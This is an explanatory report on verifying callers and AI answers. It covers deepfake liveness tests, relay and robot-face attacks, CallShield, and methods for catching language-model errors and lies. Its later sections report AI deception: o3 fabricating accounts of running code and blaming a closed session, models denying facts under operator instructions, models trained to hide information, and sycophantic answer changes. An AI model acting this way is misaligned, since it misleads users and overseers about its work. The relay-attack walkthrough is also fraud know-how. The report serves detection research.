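| LED marking | Lamp with ten kinds of LED | Owner of the venue | Nothing, unless the message has a cryptographic tag |

An unpredictable colour, shape or vibration, like a random gesture, stops a prepared video but not a live impostor whose software can imitate the effect quickly. Real-time generators such as MirageLSD may make such imitation easier, since their developers want to improve how they handle light. The moiré badge relies only on being difficult to imitate and, unlike a live test, gives forgers unlimited time.

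A secret code doesn't become easier to guess when generators improve, but it has practical drawbacks. Whoever keeps the code can also use it to make convincing fakes, so the public has to trust that person or organisation. Michael and colleagues list control of access to the codes as an open question. As with other kinds of marking, a forger can also avoid the code by setting a fake speech somewhere that doesn't have one, such as a car park.

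None of the methods establishes who is present. A robot face in front of a real camera would reflect the light and blur with the phone, so in principle it could pass all of these tests without any editing.

### What screen light reveals about an honest caller

The light that a verifier uses to test a caller's face can also reveal which application the caller is using. Huang and colleagues built FaceTell, a system that infers this from an ordinary video call. They recorded 24 students in 13 rooms over Zoom, Teams, Skype and WeChat. Each student opened 28 applications in turn, such as email, Excel and Netflix, for a minute each. FaceTell identified the application from the light on the face with 99.3% accuracy, even though many frames had low resolution.

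The method works because different parts of the face reflect different parts of the screen. When the left half of a screen was red and the right half blue, one side of the face was measurably redder. The smallest picture the team could detect filled a sixteenth of the screen, so the method can't read text. The layout of an application, however, is often distinctive enough to recognize.

The 99.3% accuracy is probably too high for a stranger on an ordinary call. FaceTell corrects its guesses by assuming that people stay in one application for a while, which suited a test with one-minute turns. Without this correction, accuracy was between 84% and 92%, depending on the type of application. All 24 students tested also seem to have supplied the training images. FaceTell recognised YouTube, which was not in the training data, as multimedia software 83% of the time. With dark colour schemes, it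 identified the type of application 64% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing.

A spy doesn't need the verifier's colour test, since any participant can record the call. But a service that checks screen light has a reason to ask for sharp video and a well-lit face, which also helps a spy. Zoom's skin-smoothing filter reduced FaceTell's accuracy to 17.9%, and a second screen in front of the face reduced it to 15.1%. But a second screen would also add its own changing colours to the verifier's test, so a caller who uses one for privacy or work could look like an impostor.

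## Tests of deployed identity checks and attacks that pass a physical test

Banks and government agencies already use some of these probes. When someone opens an account from home, an app typically compares their face with the photo on an identity document and runs a liveness check, which is meant to confirm that a living person is in front of the camera.

Vendors call a liveness check active if the user has to do something and passive otherwise, which differs from how this report uses active probing and passive inspection. CITeR (2025), a biometrics research centre, notes that the standard ISO/IEC 30107 doesn't define "active". The standard instead divides checks into those with no challenge, those that rely on an involuntary response, such as the reflection of randomly coloured light, and those that rely on a voluntary response, such as a smile at a set moment. Unlocking an iPhone X with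 a face takes no effort from the owner, so most vendors would call the check passive. In this report it counts as active probing, because the phone's camera randomises the order in which it takes flat pictures and depth maps.

### Fakes sent straight to the software

*Seeing is Living?* (Changjiang Li and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of how commercial liveness services handle deepfakes. Li and colleagues built LiveBugger, a program that makes fake videos of a victim and submits them to the liveness services that cloud companies rent to other firms. Some of these services judged a picture or a silent clip, while others asked the user to read out digits or perform an action. Most had no defence against deepfakes, and the defences of the others were inconsistent, sometimes catching high-quality fakes and missing crude ones. The study also found that an attacker could exploit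 a service's bias by sex or race when choosing whom to impersonate. The vendors confirmed the findings.

These results are four years old, so they are poor evidence of current error rates. But Firc and colleagues cite 2024 research in which injected streams also defeated the liveness software that developers build into mobile apps, even when the vendor advertised an active test.

Testing under ISO/IEC 30107-3 would not have revealed the problem, because a product can miss 0% of attacks in those tests and still accept a face swap from a virtual camera. The European standards body CEN filled part of this gap in 2024 with CEN/TS 18099, a specification for testing resistance to injection. It treats the route into the application separately from the content the attacker sends, which is useful because a product may recognise a common virtual camera and still accept the same fake from a hardware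 device that poses as a webcam. ISO and IEC have been working on an international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456.

### The US government's tests

The Science and Technology Directorate of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests commercial products at a facility in Maryland. In an early round, known as RIVTD, the active products rejected between 3.5% and 58.6% of genuine users, and none met the DHS benchmark for false alarms, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. They rejected older people significantly more often in 10 of 12 test combinations. They did better at stopping attacks, and 10 of the 12 combinations reached the required level against the simplest class of attack, while six did so against the harder classes.

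Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that two active and two passive products stopped every attack in that round. But one product had an error rate of 88% on printouts and screens, against a median of 2%, and would have given a bank almost no protection from these attacks. Results also varied by smartphone model.

DHS ran another test in 2025, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). Paravision, one of the vendors, describes RIVR's liveness track as part of a DHS effort to set operational benchmarks for remote identity checks. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of six active products reached the required missed-attack rate, compared with one of 12 passive products. The passive products did better on false alarms, with eight reaching the required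 rate, compared with two active products.

Of the 12 passive products, only Paravision's both caught enough attacks and accepted enough genuine users. It missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. The company's product chief concluded that passive liveness is no longer the weaker option. This is true of his product, but the other 11 let through too many attacks, so the result is weak support for passive checks in general.

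The active and passive products were also tested differently. *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), a vendor's press release, explains that the passive products processed samples DHS had collected earlier, while real users went through the whole capture process with the active products. Users who hold the phone badly or misunderstand an instruction can therefore add to an active product's false alarms, while stored samples help a passive product avoid some of these errors. The reported times aren't comparable either, because Paravision's 2.3 seconds covers only the software's processing of a sample, whereas the 23 seconds for the active product from Idemia, another vendor, covers a complete transaction. Stored samples also can't respond to a probe, so the passive track could not measure any benefit from random light or a randomised camera.

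DHS published the 2025 results without the vendors' names, and the companies that did well then identified themselves, so a buyer can find out who made the best products but not who made the worst. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) reports that DHS plans to publish named results from the third rally. The second rally, RIVR-2, uses harder test data and adds deepfake detection. It also covers AI-generated identity documents, according to *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026). DHS set out the benchmarks for RIVR-2 in October 2026. Until it publishes error rates, the 2025 figures are the best guide to commercial products, but they measure resistance to objects held in front of a camera, not to injected video.

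### What an alarm is worth

Most alarms are false when attacks are rare, and a short formula gives the odds that a flagged session is an attack:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (1 − missed-attack rate) / false-alarm rate

The system of Firc and colleagues missed 2.8% of attacks and raised false alarms in 11.1% of genuine sessions. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.972/0.111, or about 8.8. If one session in 1,000 is an attack, an alarm raises the odds from 1:999 to about 1:114, so fewer than one flagged session in 100 is an attack. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.028/0.889, which lowers them to about 1:32,000.

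The same calculation for the products from the 2025 rally gives very different results. Identy.io's release says that only its product accepted no attacks, so it must be the anonymous product with a false-alarm rate of about 6%.

| Check | Missed attacks | False alarms | Flagged sessions that are attacks, if 1 session in 1,000 is an attack | The same, if 1 in 10 is an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
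| Firc and colleagues | 2.8% | 11.1% | 0.9% | 49% |
| Identy.io (active) | 0% | about 6% | 1.6% | 65% |
| Idemia (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% | 2.0% | 69% |
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | 0.5% (upper limit) | 16% | 96% |

Firc and colleagues injected face swaps, while DHS presented objects to a camera, so the table isn't a ranking. Identy.io's product stopped every attack in its test, but if one session in 1,000 were an attack, about 60 of every 61 people it flagged would be honest.

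A bank can make a larger share of its alarms correct without a better detector by choosing when to run the check. Attacks are probably much more common among callers who ask to change the payee of a large transfer than among people who log in to see their balance. If one in ten of the first group were an attacker, even Firc and colleagues' system would be right about half the time it raised an alarm. Telephoning everyone it flagged would then be practical.

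We can't tell from fraud statistics which row of assumptions is realistic. *CALLSHIELD* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) cites a Consumer Federation of America study, which reports that Americans lost $16 billion to fraud in 2024 and that nearly half of the victims were first contacted by phone or text message. This total covers every kind of deception, and it can't be used to calculate a fraud rate because nobody counts the honest calls. Complaints to the FBI have the same limits. Even those the bureau classes as related to AI don't measure live face swaps, because they may concern a generated profile picture, a cloned voicemail or a pre-made video like the one in the Arup case. Victims also can't report fakes they never noticed, and some blame AI for an ordinary impostor with a good script.

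### Relay attacks

An attacker can avoid the flaws of synthetic video by having a real person answer the challenge. Suppose a fraudster applies for a loan in Anna's name, and the bank's application asks for a turn of the head to the left. The fraudster, already on a video call with Anna as a supposed bank employee, asks her to make the same movement and feeds her picture into the application. Anna's face, the light and the shadows are real, and the gesture fits the challenge, but the application is fraudulent because Anna doesn't know that she is applying for a loan.

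Marti Motoyama and colleagues found in 2010 that services were selling CAPTCHA solutions, typed by hired workers, for roughly a dollar per thousand. Hiring someone to pass a bank's face check is harder, because the bank also compares the face with an identity document. A fraudster needs either the victim or a paid accomplice, who opens an account under their own, correct identity and hands it over.

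Relaying takes time, so a verifier might detect it by timing the response. In 1993, Stefan Brands and David Chaum described a way to do this for electronic devices, called distance bounding. The verifier sends random bits one at a time, and the device must answer each immediately. No signal travels faster than light, so a device that answers within a microsecond is at most 150 metres away. The method doesn't work for a human face, because the eye needs about 150 milliseconds to follow a moving dot, and light travels 45,000 kilometres in that time, more than the distance around the Earth. The verifier could look for the extra delay that a second video call adds, as with rendering delay, but an honest caller with a slow connection may have the same delay.

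Changing the content of the challenge might work better than timing it. A victim who would readily turn her head for a stranger would probably hesitate to say aloud, "I am applying for a loan of $20,000". A challenge that states what the response will authorise gives the victim a chance to notice the fraud and refuse. It does nothing against a willing accomplice, and a persuasive fraudster could convince a victim that the sentence is only a test phrase.

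### A robot face in front of a real camera

Robots that imitate faces may let an attacker do without the real person. *RoboFake* (Chen and Xu, 2026) describes an attack in which a humanoid robot wears a replica of a real person's face, speaks in a cloned voice and moves its lips in time with the speech. Because the camera films a physical object, the video has no blending edge or generator's fingerprint, and its shadows, reflections and motion blur are real.

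Nobody has shown such an attack to work, and the robot faces available today are plainly not human. Chen and Xu used another group's published recordings of a lip-syncing robot. They had 39 clips of the physical robot and 13 clips in which a talking-face generator had synthesised the same robot speaking the same sentences. They ran six public deepfake detectors on single frames, setting each detector's threshold to flag 5% of genuine faces from a standard collection.

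| Detector | Physical robot frames flagged | Genuine human frames flagged, after similar processing |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 99.9% | 10.9% |
| SRM | 99.5% | 11.6% |
| F3Net | 96.7% | 14.7% |
| Xception | 46.7% | 10.3% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 6.4% | 11.0% |
| SBI | 4.4% | 6.7% |

At these thresholds, EfficientNet-B4 and SBI flagged the robot less often than they flagged people. All the detectors still tended to score the robot higher than people, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.95. A threshold suited to this footage would therefore have caught more of it, but a verifier who doesn't expect a robot has no reason to choose that threshold.

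High scores are not evidence that the detectors recognised a forgery. Chen and Xu could test this with the two sets of clips, because a detector of synthesis should score the synthesised robot higher than the filmed one. When they hid everything except the face, EfficientNet-B4, F3Net and SRM scored the filmed robot higher. Those three seem to respond to how unlike a human the face looks. Ordinary JPEG compression at a quality setting of 75 also cut the share of robot frames that the detector Effort flagged from 99.9% to 33.2%.

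Three liveness models, trained to reject photos, masks and similar objects, were better suited to the task but gave inconsistent results. MiniFASNet, a model small enough for a phone, flagged every frame of the physical robot, but also 14% of the human frames. AENet flagged 98.2% of the frames from the 39 clips but none from a separate ten-second recording of the same robot. MN3 flagged 18.3% of the clip frames, hardly more than the 13.9% it flagged for people whose heads were turned to the same angle. All the material came from one robot and three sentences, so these percentages could differ considerably for another robot.

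Chen and Xu hypothesise that a robot able to perform the requested action will pass challenge-response tests and active probes, but they did not test this. They are very likely right about probes that change the scene, such as a coloured screen or SFake's vibration, because these affect whatever is in front of the camera.

The condition that the robot can perform the action is harder to meet. A head on a stand has no hand to pass across its face. Pressing a finger into the cheek would show how the material dents, and few robots could convincingly stick out a tongue or drink from a glass. These challenges would test robotics rather than image generation, and an attacker would need new hardware for each new demand. A verifier could try them with very little effort, though honest callers may find them ridiculous.

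Chen and Xu expect checks for signs of life to keep working longer than checks for signs of forgery, because silicone has no blood flow and shouldn't change colour with a heartbeat. This is plausible for the robots they describe. But the colour change cameras measure is tiny, and an attacker who already has a robotic head might be able to imitate it with small lights under the skin, though nobody appears to have tried.

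### CallShield

A common response to these attacks is that identity checks shouldn't rely on a face or a voice. The verifier can ask for something that only the right person has, or use a second channel, as the Arup clerk did when he contacted head office. The simplest version is a code word, but its owner has to say it aloud to use it. Cryptography lets someone prove they have a secret without revealing it.

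CallShield, the system that Rabhi and colleagues built, does this during an ordinary phone call, without an internet connection. It hides data in the speech as a faint watermark. Beforehand, the two parties have to store the same secret key on their phones, for example when a customer registers with a bank. The check then has four steps:

1. The caller's phone hides a short fixed signal in the outgoing speech, which announces that it wants to prove who is calling.
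2. The receiver's phone generates a random challenge of 128 bits, half of them a number for this occasion only and half an identifier for the session, and sends it back through the call.
3. The caller's phone feeds the challenge and the key into HMAC, a function whose output nobody can predict without the key, and sends back 128 bits of the result.
4. The receiver's phone does the same calculation with its own copy of the key. If the results match, it accepts the caller and sends a closing signal.

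This test relies purely on active probing. A recording of an earlier call fails because the challenge is new, and a perfect clone of the voice doesn't help because the test doesn't check the voice. An attacker without the key could only guess, with a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right, and none got through in the experiments. Better generators don't improve these odds for the attacker, but they do improve the odds against every challenge that depends on a face.

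CallShield's check is slow because its watermark carries only one bit in each 40 milliseconds of speech, or 25 bits a second. Phone lines corrupt some of the bits, so CallShield expands each 128-bit message to 511 bits, from which the receiver's phone can recover the original even if 55 bits are wrong. The challenge and the response therefore take 20.4 seconds each to send. With the short signals and repeated messages, the whole check takes 63 seconds on average.

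A small drop in bit accuracy makes many more messages fail. Rabhi and colleagues measured 92% accuracy on clean speech with the weaker watermark, which means about 41 errors in a 511-bit message. A message with more than 55 errors needs repeating. If the errors are independent, this happens to about one message in 100 at 92% accuracy and about one in four at 90%, where the average is 51 errors. CallShield allows up to three repeats, which helps explain why the complete check succeeded in 99.2% of runs with clean audio and more than 95% with noise, echo and filtering. These runs used recorded telephone conversations over simulated phone lines, so success rates may be lower on real networks.

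CallShield authenticates the phone rather than the person using it, so anyone who steals an unlocked phone, or forces its owner to make the call, passes. The calculation covers only the random challenge, not the words that follow, so the receiver has to assume that nobody takes over the line afterwards. Rabhi and colleagues make this assumption explicit by excluding attackers who hijack a call in progress.

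A call without the starting signal is merely unauthenticated. As with a missing watermark, the signal's absence counts against the caller only if the genuine caller would certainly have used it. If a bank promised its customers that every call would carry the signal, a caller who claimed to be the bank but didn't send it would be suspicious. But the signal's absence wouldn't help a customer tell a cousin who hasn't installed the software from a fraudster.

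### Proving identity to strangers

CallShield can't help two people who have never exchanged a key, such as an employer interviewing an applicant or a hospital phoning a patient's relatives for the first time. In these cases, someone both sides already trust has to vouch for the stranger.

The authority that issues a mobile driver's licence signs the holder's details, and the holder's phone stores a private key that never leaves it. A verifier checks the signature with the authority's public key, then sends a fresh challenge for the phone to sign. The two sides need no shared secret, and a perfect picture of a licence would fail because the verifier checks signatures, not appearance. Kimery (2026) reports in *Login.gov adds mobile driver’s licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing* that Login.gov, the US government's shared sign-in service, now accepts these licences. The agency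 that runs it is adding other cryptographic and device-based defences against deepfakes and expanding its use of biometrics.

The biometric check remains because somebody has to decide who receives the credential. If the authority issues it in person, a clerk can look at the applicant and the paper records. If it issues the credential remotely, the applicant sends a selfie and a photo of an old document, and trust in the credential depends on the checks that DHS tested. The same problem arises when a customer loses a phone and asks for a new key.

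Document checks were the weakest part of the 2025 rally. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that one product rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of fraudulent ones, so it was more likely to accept a fraudulent document than a genuine one.

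## Experiments that question language models about their own statements

The only thing in doubt about a chatbot's answer is whether it is true. Passive inspection means reading the answer for signs of error or deceit, while active probing means asking further questions whose answers must be consistent with the first.

A verifier who questions a language model can check whether its answers are consistent with each other and with facts the verifier already knows. The verifier can also compare the model's account of its own actions with any record of them, such as a log of the programs it ran. The verifier relies on these checks because no physical law connects a model's second answer to its first. In a video call, by contrast, physics determines how real skin should look when the verifier changes the light on the caller's face.

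These constraints are weaker than the laws of physics. Checking answers for consistency can't establish that they are true, because false statements can be perfectly consistent with one another. Known facts can be used to test whether answers are true, but people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know. A log is better evidence, but it covers only actions, and the user often can't see it.

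### Asking the same question again

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this variation to find confabulations, which they define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answered KRAS G12D.

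Their measure, semantic entropy, ignores differences in wording, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. It takes three steps:

1. Ask the question ten times, starting afresh each time.
2. Use a language model to compare the answers, and put two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
3. Calculate −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of the answers in each group.

The verifier asks the model the same question ten times in separate sessions and computes the entropy of the meanings of its answers. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if all ten differ. The verifier distrusts answers whose entropy is above a threshold, and it doesn't need to know the right answer. The model can't coordinate its answers, even though the repeated question is easy to predict, because each session starts without memory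 of the others.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from 2023 on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.790. Entropy calculated without this grouping scored 0.691. Showing a model its own answers and asking whether the most likely one was true scored 0.698, so disagreement in meaning between answers was a better indicator of errors than the model's own judgment.

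They also applied the method to longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, which software split into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Disagreement among the answers again predicted errors better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

Some false alarms come from the grouping. One model gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 in some answers and as 1998 in others, and the program counted this as disagreement.

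Consistent errors are a more serious problem, because asking the model more times doesn't reveal them. In a summary from the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar warns that the method won't catch a model that makes the same mistake every time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) measured how often this happens with Llama 3 8B, a small open model. For about 12% of its wrong answers to a set of reading questions, all ten responses were identical, so their semantic entropy was zero. The share of undetectable errors must be at least that high, since a model can also repeat an error in different words.

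Reasoning models are harder to check because they write out long working before they answer. According to *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025), grouping responses by meaning typically fails on lengthy reasoning, so the usual methods compare only the final answers. These methods would miss the error when a model repeatedly reaches the same wrong answer through contradictory reasoning.

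### Cross-examination by a second model

A verifier can look for contradictions by asking different questions instead of repeating one. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) automated this in *LM vs LM* with two language models, an examiner and an examinee. The examiner receives one of the examinee's claims and writes questions about it. After reading the answers, it can ask follow-up questions for up to five turns before judging the claim correct or incorrect. In one example, the examinee had named Hera as the Greek god of marriage. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, the examinee answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the original claim.

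The examiner and examinee can be the same model with different instructions. The next table shows results for ChatGPT in both roles, with each claim examined three times and the majority verdict taken. The last column is calculated from the published precision and the share of claims that were wrong.

| Question set | Claims that were wrong | Wrong claims caught by asking "Are you sure?" | Wrong claims caught by cross-examination | Correct claims rejected by cross-examination |
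|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 19% | 25% | 76% | about 3% |
| TriviaQA | 23% | 18% | 81% | about 4% |
| Natural Questions | 47% | 29% | 76% | about 14% |
| PopQA | 54% | 36% | 84% | about 15% |

Cross-examination caught far more errors than a single challenge, but it also rejected about one correct claim in seven on the two harder sets. When Cohen and colleagues removed the follow-up questions from examinations by GPT-3, the catch rate was six to seven points lower than for a majority vote of three full examinations, but about the same as for one full examination. Some of the benefit attributed to the follow-up questions may therefore come from repeating the examination.

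Cohen and colleagues also read 96 examinations, half of which had ended in the wrong verdict. In about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had answered at least one question wrongly. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six). When the examiner asked about this, the examinee repeated the number and added that three edges meet at each vertex. Both answers are true of a cube, so an examiner that looks only for contradictions would not find one. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a set of false claims that support one another.

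Wrong answers during questioning can also lead the examiner to reject a true claim. They occurred in about 45% of the cases where the examiner rejected a true claim.

### Unrelated questions after a lie

Semantic entropy and cross-examination are designed to detect a model's mistakes. A model can also give a false answer to a question it normally answers correctly, for instance because its instructions tell it to sell a product. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, call this a lie, without assuming that the model has human-like intentions. Direct questions do little to expose such lies. GPT-3.5 reaffirmed its lies in more than 80% of cases when asked follow-up questions, and it never admitted a lie when asked "Did you just lie?"

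After a suspicious statement, one lie-detection program asks the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions unrelated to it, resetting the conversation after each one so that the answers don't influence each other. Some questions concern lying, such as whether it sometimes feels good to lie. Others ask about simple facts, such as whether Venezuela is in Asia, and the rest have no right answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. A classifier gives each question a weight, adds up the weights of the questions answered with yes, and converts the total into a probability that the statement was a lie.

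Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the classifier only on responses from GPT-3.5, which was instructed either to lie or to be honest. The classifier's AUC was above 0.99 on topics it had not seen and at least 0.94 on four versions of GPT-3 trained to lie. In 52 role-play scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie but no instruction to do so, the AUC was 0.76. When a user suggested a wrong answer and the model agreed, the AUC was 0.42, worse than guessing, but it rose to 0.74 when the classifier used the probabilities of yes and no instead of the model's yes-or-no answers.

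The answers seem to reveal whether the model is likely to lie next rather than whether its last statement was false. The classifier's score correlated strongly with how often the model later lied. When Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced an honest model's correct answer with a wrong one, the score stayed low. When they told a model to lie but gave it no question to lie about, the classifier wrongly flagged it as lying. A model that lies about only one subject should therefore be harder to detect, which is consistent with the drop to 0.76 in the role-play scenarios.

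### Trained liars

Newer tests include models trained to lie about particular subjects. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains about 73,000 honest and dishonest responses from four open models. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements accepted, so guessing scores 0.5. The follow-up method and probes that read a model's internal activity both scored close to 0.5 in many settings.

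Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, question whether such results are a fair test of lie detectors. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to treat that as true or learned to repeat the sentence automatically, and neither would be a lie. At the UK's AI Security Institute, they trained 13 versions of two recent Qwen models with hidden behaviours and kept only the responses in which the written reasoning showed that the model had the relevant information. One model learned to treat every user as female. It used feminine forms when translating a user's sentence into French, but denied having any information when a user asked whether it knew their gender.

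On models that had only been told to lie, the follow-up method had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85, and across 31 open models it worked better on the more capable ones. On models trained to lie, its balanced accuracy fell to 0.50. The balanced accuracy of a probe that reads the model's internal activity while it answers "Did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

The training may not be the main reason the follow-up method failed. Cooney and colleagues also produced the gender behaviour with instructions alone, and the method again scored close to 0.5. A model that conceals one fact may not answer unrelated questions any differently, as the results of Pacchiardi and colleagues already suggested. The probe scored much higher on the instructed version, at 0.85, so the training probably does explain its poor result on the trained version.

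The best detector was passive, a separate model that read the whole conversation, including the suspect model's written reasoning. It scored 0.82 on the trained liars, partly because Cooney and colleagues had discarded responses whose reasoning didn't reveal the hidden information. A lying model that kept its reasoning uninformative would be much harder to detect.

### Why reading beat questioning in a contest

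In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Aletheia's Quest to build lie detectors for open models with between 27 and 120 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI, whose team led for most of the month, published the scores of the organisers' standard methods beside its own. These are the average AUCs of the methods that had no access to the suspect model's internals:

| Method | Iris test set | Notus test set | Overall |
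|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated follow-up questions | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Suspect model evaluates itself | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Small separate model reads the conversation | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| EleutherAI's reading method | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

The last row has an unfair advantage, because EleutherAI's two researchers built around 290 detectors during the month, whereas nobody had a reason to improve the standard methods. Comparing the first and third rows is fairer. Reading did much better on Iris, but neither method was much better than guessing on Notus.

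EleutherAI's method checks the suspect model's reply without asking the model any questions. A small judge model first answers the user's question from its own knowledge, without seeing the reply. It then rewrites the reply as a list of factual claims and decides whether any of them is false or misleading. This works well on lies such as the claim, in the contest's practice data, that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country.

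The judge model uses its own knowledge as well as the text it is given. EleutherAI showed this with 120 trivia questions, half of which the suspect model always answered correctly and half of which it always got wrong. Every question was paired with the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. The reply's wording therefore gave no evidence, but three judge models still separated false denials from true ones with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether the judge itself could answer the question was a better predictor, with an AUC of about 0.82. Language models are trained on much of the same text, so if one can answer a question, another probably can too.

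Reading therefore won partly because the lies were about common knowledge. EleutherAI expects such methods to work less well as models become more capable and make false statements about judgements that a weaker judge can't check. Questioning would be most useful in those cases, but the contest provides no evidence that it would work.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, compared the two approaches more directly. They collected about 200,000 labelled responses and either asked the model "Did you lie?" or asked it to judge the same conversation as an outsider. Judging as an outsider was more accurate at every model size. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, reached AUCs of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts, but some conversations contained an explicit instruction to lie, which makes those lies easy to detect. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, had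 AUCs from 0.46 to 0.80.

Training Gemma to answer the question correctly raised its AUC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data. On other kinds it reached 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than the untrained model. For example, detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play. The model seems to have learned what each kind of lie looks like, much as trace detectors learn the flaws of particular generators.

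Developers can also try to make models' answers more honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early method that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. As with proactive marking, a verifier would rely on the developer to do this training, and an operator who wanted a model to deceive people could skip it.

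### A program that o3 never ran

A verifier can also ask a model how it arrived at an answer. In April 2025, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model had no tool for running code in these tests. The researchers questioned it themselves, then had another language model play the user in many more conversations. They searched the transcripts for claims about actions that o3 could not have taken.

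In one conversation, the user asked for a random prime number. The model gave a long number and claimed to have tested it, and when questioned further, it described a Python program and the program's output. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a mistake in copying it from the terminal. The user asked for the real prime, and the model replied that it had closed the Python session and lost the number. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer.

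Each of the model's replies was consistent with the earlier ones, and it cited the lost session to explain why it had no better evidence. The user could expose the story only with outside knowledge that the number had other factors and that o3 couldn't run programs. Someone who knew neither fact might have trusted the model more after questioning it, because every question produced more supporting detail.

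Transluce found such fabrications more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. But the automated questioner was set up to find them, so the transcripts don't show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

One explanation Transluce offered is that these models discard their reasoning after each reply. When a user later asks how the model reached an answer, the model no longer has access to that reasoning and can only produce a plausible account. Hopkins and colleagues suggest something similar about models that justify an answer without mentioning the hint that led them to it. A model may therefore give false answers about its own workings even when it has not been trained or instructed to conceal them.

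### Pressure on a correct answer

Questioning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues gave ten language models classification tasks and then challenged their answers with questions such as "Are you sure?" On average, the models changed their answers 46% of the time and their accuracy fell by 17%.

A changed answer is evidence that the first answer was wrong only if the model changes wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose a challenge overturns 60% of a model's wrong answers and 40% of its right ones. A change then multiplies the odds that the first answer was wrong by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If the odds were one to four beforehand, they rise to three to eight, so the first answer is still more likely to be right than wrong.

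Those models are now several generations old, but newer ones also change their answers under pressure. Hopkins and colleagues found that when a user expressed a wrong opinion, models contradicted their own earlier answers to agree with it in a significant minority of cases. They first attributed every change towards the user's opinion to pressure, but then found that many were probably random, since answers sometimes moved away from the user's suggestion. To interpret a changed answer, a verifier therefore needs to know how much answers vary without pressure. Repeating the question neutrally in separate sessions, as for semantic entropy, would measure this.

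Neutral questions can also reveal pressure from the company that operates a chatbot. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that leading models often lie under pressure, and that larger models are more accurate but no more honest. In one scenario that Hopkins and colleagues took from this benchmark, a model was instructed to manage a well-known family's public image. When asked plainly whether a family member had been convicted and imprisoned, the model correctly said yes, but it denied the rumour when a local resident asked about it.

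The contradiction exposes the lie without any analysis of the denial's wording. But the test requires a version of the question that the model answers honestly, and a customer can't remove a company's instructions to its chatbot. A customer who knew which model the company was using could ask it the same question through another service.

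## Experiments that test a model's claims by intervention and checkable work

Further questions can expose contradictions in a language model's answers, but consistent answers may still be false. For some claims, a verifier can use a probe that accepts a false answer only with a small, known probability, however capable the model is. For others, the verifier can change one thing about the model or its task and compare the effect with the model's claim.

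### A random check on a matrix product

Suppose a program returns a matrix C as the product of A and B. Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a way to check C with less computation than repeating the multiplication. The verifier sets each entry of a vector r to 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is right, the two are always equal.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The true product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the program claims (4, 6) and (10, 13). The four possible vectors are equally likely:

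| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Error caught |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Error caught |

A false product of any size passes one round with probability at most 1/2. Each wrong entry of C is multiplied by one entry of r. With the other coin flips fixed, changing that entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the mismatch in that row by the size of the error, so the mismatch can be zero for at most one of the two values. Each new round at least halves the probability, so a false product passes 20 rounds with probability less than one in a million.

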